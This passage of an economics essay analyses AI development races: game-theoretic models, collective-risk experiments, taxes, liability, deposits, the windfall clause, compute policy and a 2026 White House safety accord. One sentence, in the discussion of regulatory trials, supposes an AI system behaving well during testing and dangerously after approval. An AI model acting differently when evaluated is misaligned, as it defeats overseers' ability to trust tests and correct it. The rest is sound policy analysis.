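Strict monitoring can make players too cautious again. If inspectors catch unsafe players half the time and deny them that round's income, imitation favours always being safe over always being unsafe, even when setbacks are very rare. With a 10% chance of a setback, two safe players earn 1 each, while two unmonitored unsafe players would expect to earn 1.8 each.

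The welfare figures leave out outsiders, even in the version with shared setbacks. With a 40% chance of a setback and no monitoring, two unsafe players together get 0.4 more per round than two safe ones. That gain would disappear if a setback also cost outsiders a quarter of everything the market paid out during the race. In the shared version, the total risk is the same whether one player or both are unsafe. If either player's setback could independently ruin both, being unsafe would be better for the pair only if each player's chance of a setback were below 29%, instead of 50%. The model therefore shows that safety rules can be too strict for risks that fall mainly on the risk-taker, but it gives little support for risk-taking when a catastrophe would strike everyone.

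*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where players compete only with those they are linked to. Placing players on a regular grid changed their behavior little. When a few players had very many links and most had few, unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races. This narrows the gap where players would otherwise take too much risk, but makes them worse off where risk-taking would benefit them.

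### A known danger point

In the cases so far, risk has mostly risen gradually. If it instead jumps at a threshold whose location everyone knows exactly, contestants can see when their next step would destroy them, so even selfish ones may stop in time.

Milinski and colleagues tested a related situation in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Each student in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common account. If the group fell short, its members lost whatever they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

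| Chance of losing the rest | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Amount kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, paying a fair share was an equilibrium that gave everyone five times as much as paying nothing, but half the groups still failed to reach the target. At 10%, players took more precaution than a planner would have chosen. They paid about €12 each on average, when the best outcome was for nobody to pay. Because they missed the target, their payments didn't make them any safer.

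Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold for catastrophe uncertain in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten contributed tokens, and each player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 tokens. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

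The reason is the hazard externality. With a known threshold and 149 tokens already in, the last token saves its giver €15. With an unknown threshold, one more token lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point. That reduction, together with a small direct return, is worth about 20 cents to the giver and €2 to the group. The more expensive tokens cost €1, so a selfish player keeps them even though the group would gain if they were given.

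In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain groups were about the tipping point. Narrowing the range of possible tipping points helped little until the range fell below a certain width, after which groups often avoided the catastrophe.

Polborn's contest has a similar dividing line. In an example with two contestants, decisiveness is 3 and the prize is worth ten times the loss from a catastrophe. The contestants can safely loosen their restraints up to level 1, and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range above that. The risk in the safest equilibrium is 33% if the range is 2 units wide, 11% if it is 1 unit wide, and zero if it is 0.8 units wide or less. If the range is narrower than two thirds of a unit, no prize is large enough to make either contestant go past level 1 when it expects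 the other to stop there.

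## How large a tax, liability or shared prize would close the gap?

Economists usually correct an externality with a Pigouvian tax, which charges decision-makers for the harm they do to others. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in 1920. In the race between A and B, A's recklessness lowers B's payoff by 8 when B is careful, so the tax on A would be 8. If the race also endangers the 1,000 outsiders, the tax rises to 3,008.

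A much smaller payment would change A's choice. A never gains more than 4.85 by being reckless, so any fine above 4.85 makes care the better choice, whether or not there are outsiders. The harm to others shows how much the externality matters, but the fine needed to prevent it depends on A's gain from recklessness.

### A charge on speed

Companies in Gan's model choose how fast to go, so a corrective charge has to match the harm a company does to its rivals by finishing a month earlier. At the joint optimum, doing so reduces its two rivals' chances of winning, a loss worth 2.5% of the company's own expected payoff. The added hazard costs them another 0.17%. The charge is therefore about 2.67% of the company's expected payoff for each month earlier it finishes, or about $47 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. The charge is a third of the racing wedge, because a company counts only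 a third of the hazard it adds.

The charge should apply only to months before month 69, the planner's finishing date. If companies also earned a rebate for finishing later, one could gain by dropping out of the race to collect it.

Counting the living public hardly changes the monthly rate. If the industry makes up 0.05% of what is at stake, the rate rises to about 2.75%, but a company owes it for every month before month 177. Around month 177, another month's delay removes very little risk, so going a month earlier does little expected harm even though a catastrophe would be enormous.

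To set this charge from scratch, a regulator would need to know how much risk a month's delay removes, how much a month's lead improves a company's chances of winning, and what everybody would lose in a catastrophe. Nobody has measured any of these well. The finishing date matters more than the exact rate. A rate that is too high does no damage, because a company can avoid the charge by finishing on the planner's date. A regulator who knew that date could also forbid companies to finish earlier.

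### Liability for whoever deploys

Tan's rivals face an all-or-nothing choice, so the correction has to cover the whole expected harm from deploying. Suppose a regulator fines the first contestant to deploy an amount P if the technology turns out to be unsafe. With the same symbols as before, the expected payoffs are

leader: qV − (1 − q)(D + P) − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

Leading is better when V is above (I + (1 − q)P)/q. A planner who counts both rivals deploys when V is above (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q. The two thresholds are equal when P = 2D, so P is 200 when D is 100.

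An ordinary Pigouvian tax would charge the leader only for its rival's loss of 100. The fine Tan calculates is twice as large because, under the cancellation effect, the leader's own loss doesn't deter it either, so the fine has to cover both losses.

If the rival would deploy only with probability p, the same calculation gives a fine of (1 + p)D, which is 150 when p is one half and 100 when p is zero. A fine of 200 can then deter too much. If each contestant expected the other to hold back, neither would deploy for a prize below 34.4, although the planner would deploy for any prize above 23.3.

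This difficulty disappears if the leader pays its rival instead of the state. With compensation of 100, the follower has no net loss, and the leader's expected payoff becomes qV − 2(1 − q)D − I, which equals the pair's total expected gain. Each contestant then has the same threshold as the planner, however likely its rival is to deploy. Tan's doubling therefore applies to fines that leave the other victim uncompensated.

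Neither version corrects the timing of deployment. Even when the two contestants together would gain more by waiting for safer technology, one that waits may lose the whole prize to its rival, so at least one of them still deploys immediately.

### Developers who disagree about the risk

The effect of a fine for unsafe deployment also depends on what the developer believes. Suppose the regulator correctly thinks the technology is safe with probability 0.9, but both rivals think the probability is 0.99. With a fine of 200, they expect to pay 2 on average instead of 20, and they deploy for any prize above 3. The fine would have to be about 2,210 for them to adopt the planner's threshold.

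A charge that the leader pays when it deploys, whatever happens afterwards, is less sensitive to such mistakes. A charge of 20, the expected value of the fine, moves the threshold to 21.2. To reach 23.3 exactly, the regulator would have to charge 22.1, and to set that charge it would need to know that the developers' belief is 0.99.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes miss the optimum because developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a controlled setting, then use any trial results to approve or withdraw the system. This reaches the optimum in their model, but it relies on the trial being safe and informative, and a system that behaved well in the trial but dangerously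 afterwards would be approved.

### Sharing the prize

The other way to reduce the hurry is to make losing less costly. Suppose the loser receives a share S of the prize if the technology is safe:

leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The catastrophe again cancels out, and leading is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)q). Setting this equal to the planner's threshold gives

S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D),

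which is 10/21, or about 48%, when I is 1, q is 0.9 and D is 100. At the planner's threshold, the expected prize is 21. The loser's 10 covers its expected loss from the catastrophe, and the winner's 11 covers its own expected loss and the cost of deployment. Both break even, so neither cares who deploys or whether anyone does.

A somewhat smaller share achieves much less. If each contestant is sure the other is about to deploy, a share of 25% raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2, and a share of 45% raises it to 11.1. At 50%, neither wants to deploy first. Tan regards a share above the calculated one as a useful margin of safety, because nobody knows the true size of the loss. But such a share doesn't prevent deployment when both would rather deploy than leave the technology unused. With an equal split and a prize of 30, each would prefer its rival to pay for deployment, but either would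 gain 2.5 by going ahead if the other refused.

### Adding outsiders

If 1,000 outsiders would also each lose 100, all of these corrections become larger.

| Correction | Two rivals only | With 1,000 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for an unsafe deployment, paid to the state | 200 | 100,200 |
| Compensation paid to everyone else harmed | 100 | 100,100 |
| Charge at deployment, whatever happens | 20 | 10,020 |
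| Part of the prize the winner gives up | 48% | 99.9% |

The fine and the charge grow because the deployer has to answer for more victims. Extending Tan's formula to outsiders gives the losing contestant 49.995% of the prize, but that split doesn't protect the outsiders. With a prize of 1,000, each contestant would expect to gain about 440 from a deployment that imposed a loss of 10,000 on outsiders, so one of them would deploy if the other didn't.

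To close the gap, the winner has to share the prize with the outsiders as well as its rival. At the planner's threshold of 11,134, the expected prize is 10,021. To break even, the winner needs 11, its rival needs 10 and the outsiders need 10,000, so the winner gives up 99.9% of the prize.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would send much of the prize to people outside the race. Under this clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely high future profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which teams give up safety to improve their chances of winning.

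Let w be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates, and let z measure how little the teams value donations. A donated dollar is worth as much to them as a dollar kept when z is 0, and nothing when z is 1. The clause then replaces the enmity e between the teams with

e × (1 − w)/(1 − wz).

If the winner donates everything, effective enmity is zero. No team gains by winning, so every team chooses full safety.

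Teams that pledge the whole prize give it up but escape the risk of catastrophe, so they may be better off. They are easier to persuade to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the main example, with two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, each team expects 0.58 without a clause if everyone's capability will be public, so both gain from the pledge if they value a donated dollar at more than about 58 cents. With five teams and e = 1, each expects only 0.07 without a clause, and the threshold falls to 7 cents.

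A team would still prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. Bova and colleagues deal with this by making the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They also assume that the winner keeps its promise, but acknowledge that a company with a decisive technology might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

They are more confident that teams wouldn't want to leave after learning who was ahead. This holds in dangerous races but not in mild ones. In the main example, suppose the teams have pledged everything and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The leader expects a payoff of 0.6 under the clause, but without it, a leader with a big enough lead could win with little risk and keep the prize. A leader would prefer no clause about 72% of the time, compared with 17% in the race with five teams and e = 1.

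A smaller pledge, agreed after capabilities are known, would avoid some of these regrets. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, a pledge of 62.5% is enough to make it choose full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader that would be fully safe anyway would gain nothing from a pledge.

### When the payer cannot pay

Courts can't collect more than a company owns, a limit Shavell analysed in a 1986 article as the judgment-proof problem. A company that might cause harm greater than its assets has an incentive to take only as much care as it would if the harm equalled its assets. If the leader in Tan's example owned 50, a fine of 200 would work like a fine of 50, and the threshold would be 6.7 instead of 23.3. In Gan's model, a catastrophe already leaves each company with nothing, so a fine afterwards would add nothing to what it stands to lose.

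Liability can still work well for smaller disasters. At $1.1 million per life, a company worth $1.75 trillion could in principle compensate for about 1.6 million deaths, though its shares would probably fall well before it had paid. Once damages exceed what the company can pay, further deaths don't increase its expected payment. After extinction, nobody would be left to collect or receive damages.

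Tan therefore proposes that contestants deposit money before they deploy, for example in escrow with an independent custodian. A contestant would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of 2D when D is the cost of a global catastrophe, and recommends making it as large as practical.

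The deposit he describes can be smaller than 2D. His formula assumes that the leader pays only if the technology is unsafe, which has a one-in-ten chance in the example. If the leader instead always forfeits the deposit when it deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 20 has the same effect as a fine of 200. A company still couldn't afford to pay for the expected harm in advance when the risk is large. With $9,000 trillion at stake, a company worth $1.75 trillion could cover the expected harm only if its deployment carried a risk of extinction below about 1 in 5,000.

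A deposit that enforces a ban on uncertified deployment only has to exceed what the contestant would gain by breaking the ban. As with the fine on A, it doesn't have to cover the expected harm. The deposit's effect then depends on how reliable the certificate is, because a contestant that gets an unsafe system certified can deploy it and keep its deposit.

Compulsory insurance would also make companies pay in advance, through premiums that rise with the risk. But insurers have limited assets too, and they would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since no one could make a claim. So insurance is useful mainly for accidents that people and courts would survive.

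In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should deter disasters too large to compensate by awarding punitive damages for smaller harms that came close to them. If unsafe systems caused n survivable accidents for every extinction, the damages for each accident would have to include 1/n of the loss from extinction, which courts could never collect. If that loss is $9,000 trillion, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay for one accident only if n were more than 5,000. Smaller damages would still help if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise, companies might just get better at avoiding or hiding the accidents that lead to lawsuits.

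Without such damages, near misses may do little to slow a race. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow one by itself. His prediction depends on his cancellation effect, so a near miss could still slow a race whose contestants were less sure that their rivals would deploy.

Courts can order a company to stop before any harm occurs, and the order's effect doesn't depend on the company's assets. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued leading AI companies in November 2026 to halt frontier development, according to Claims Journal. If they won, the order would end the race between those companies, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals. A permanent halt would also be much stricter than the slowdown that Gan's planner chooses.

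### Compute prices and slower adoption

Governments may find it easier to change the price of compute than to tax speed or risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, contestants buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Using 1% more compute for safety raises the odds of a safe outcome by α%, and using 1% more for performance raises performance by β%. Each 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by θ%, because more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

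Using 1% more compute for both purposes therefore changes the odds of safety by about α − θβ percent. When contestants are identical, a higher price of compute makes the race safer only if θ is above α/β, so a regulator would need to know θ to choose between taxing compute and subsidising it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads contestants to halve their compute for both purposes. The odds of safety rise by 19% if θ is 1.5 but fall by 16% if θ is 0.5.

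Subsidies to a single contestant can also help or harm. A large enough subsidy raises the odds of safety as high as the regulator wants, because the favoured contestant gets so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may lead the other contestant to take less care over safety. This can happen even when the money goes to the more safety-conscious contestant, unless its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. These results come from numerical tests of many cases, not from general proofs. The subsidies tested were for compute, which contestants can spend on performance, so the results might not hold for a subsidy paid only for safety work.

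Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that taxing or restricting resources isn't always right. Dziuda told UChicago News that it may be better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A government project that puts safety before speed also helps in their model, because private companies would respond by becoming more careful.

Regulators could also limit where people use a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model its spread across sectors while society learns how dangerous it is, and find that gradual adoption is best. If the damage from misuse is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The published version's abstract adds the condition that the damage must be large. One reason for the slower spread is that faster growth increases both what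 society could gain later and what it could lose, which makes it more valuable to learn about the danger first.

Companies adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage, and applying the same regulation to every sector generally can't fix this completely. Suppose one sector gains 3 from the technology and does 1 of damage to others, while another gains 5 and does 8 of damage. A uniform tax must exceed 5 to stop the harmful use, but that also stops the useful one. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative answer as a tax on machine learning plus restrictions on particular sectors. Their model has no prize for finishing first, so it shows why society might want slower adoption but not how strongly competitors would resist it.

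### What one company can do alone

Voluntary restraint needs no tax, but in Gan's model it achieves little unless every company takes part. The table shows what happens when one of the three companies limits its research and the other two respond in their own interest. Without any limit, each company uses 50% of its compute for research and the risk is 75%.

| Limit on research | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company adopts the limit | Risk if all three adopt it |
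|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (joint optimum) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, restraint by one company alone achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would, mainly because the other two are still racing each other.

By Gan's payoff formula, a limit of 10% leaves the company's expected payoff almost unchanged, because the lower risk makes up for its smaller chance of winning. A limit of 0.06% lowers its payoff by about a fifth and more than doubles each rival's. A company could therefore slow down moderately and lose little, but going all the way to the joint optimum would make it worse off while benefiting its rivals.

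Rivals don't always slow down in response. Gan finds that, for small changes, they do so only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a company without it, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be worth more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. By contrast, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off.

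### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team is to check that the company's internal controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are to provide further oversight.

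The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord doesn't change the companies' reasons to race, so it can reduce risk only by improving safety work.

That improvement could be worthwhile but falls far short of closing the gap. Even if the audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the baseline share, the companies would race faster and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If they kept research at 50%, the risk would fall to about 46%. The accord doesn't require any such increase in safety spending.

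Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would still leave each company free to choose its own speed. But regulation could help in another way, because Tan's deposits need an independent body to certify systems before deployment, and the accord's outside auditors could become one. They would need the legal power to refuse a certificate, and the law would have to make companies pay for ignoring a refusal.

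### Promises to slow down together

The heads of the leading companies have said they would like a slower race. After Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2026, Amodei called in September for the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on developing the tools that pacing would need. Later that month, all four men's companies signed an accord that didn't mention pace.

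The two positions are consistent with self-interest. In Gan's baseline, a common slowdown to the joint optimum would more than triple each company's expected payoff, so a company has good reason to want one. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in UChicago News that companies may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

A company that wants an agreement can still gain by breaking it. If the other two companies stuck to the 69-month pace, the third could raise its expected payoff by roughly 70% by finishing after about 35 months. The risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 17%, and each of the other two would lose nearly half of its expected payoff. The model therefore supports Amodei's doubts about enforcement, which Fudenberg and Koh quote.

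A company would no longer gain by breaking the agreement if it expected to forfeit a little over 70% of its value for doing so. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that penalty is about $1.3 trillion, which it could hardly raise in cash but might be able to pledge in shares. Unlike compensation for a catastrophe, this is less than the company owns. The penalty would have to be larger if inspectors might miss a violation. If they caught only three violations in four, it would have to be nearly the company's entire value.

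Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Gan points out that American guidance already allows some joint research and safety standards after a case-by-case review. He suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The companies could also ask the government to set and enforce the limit.
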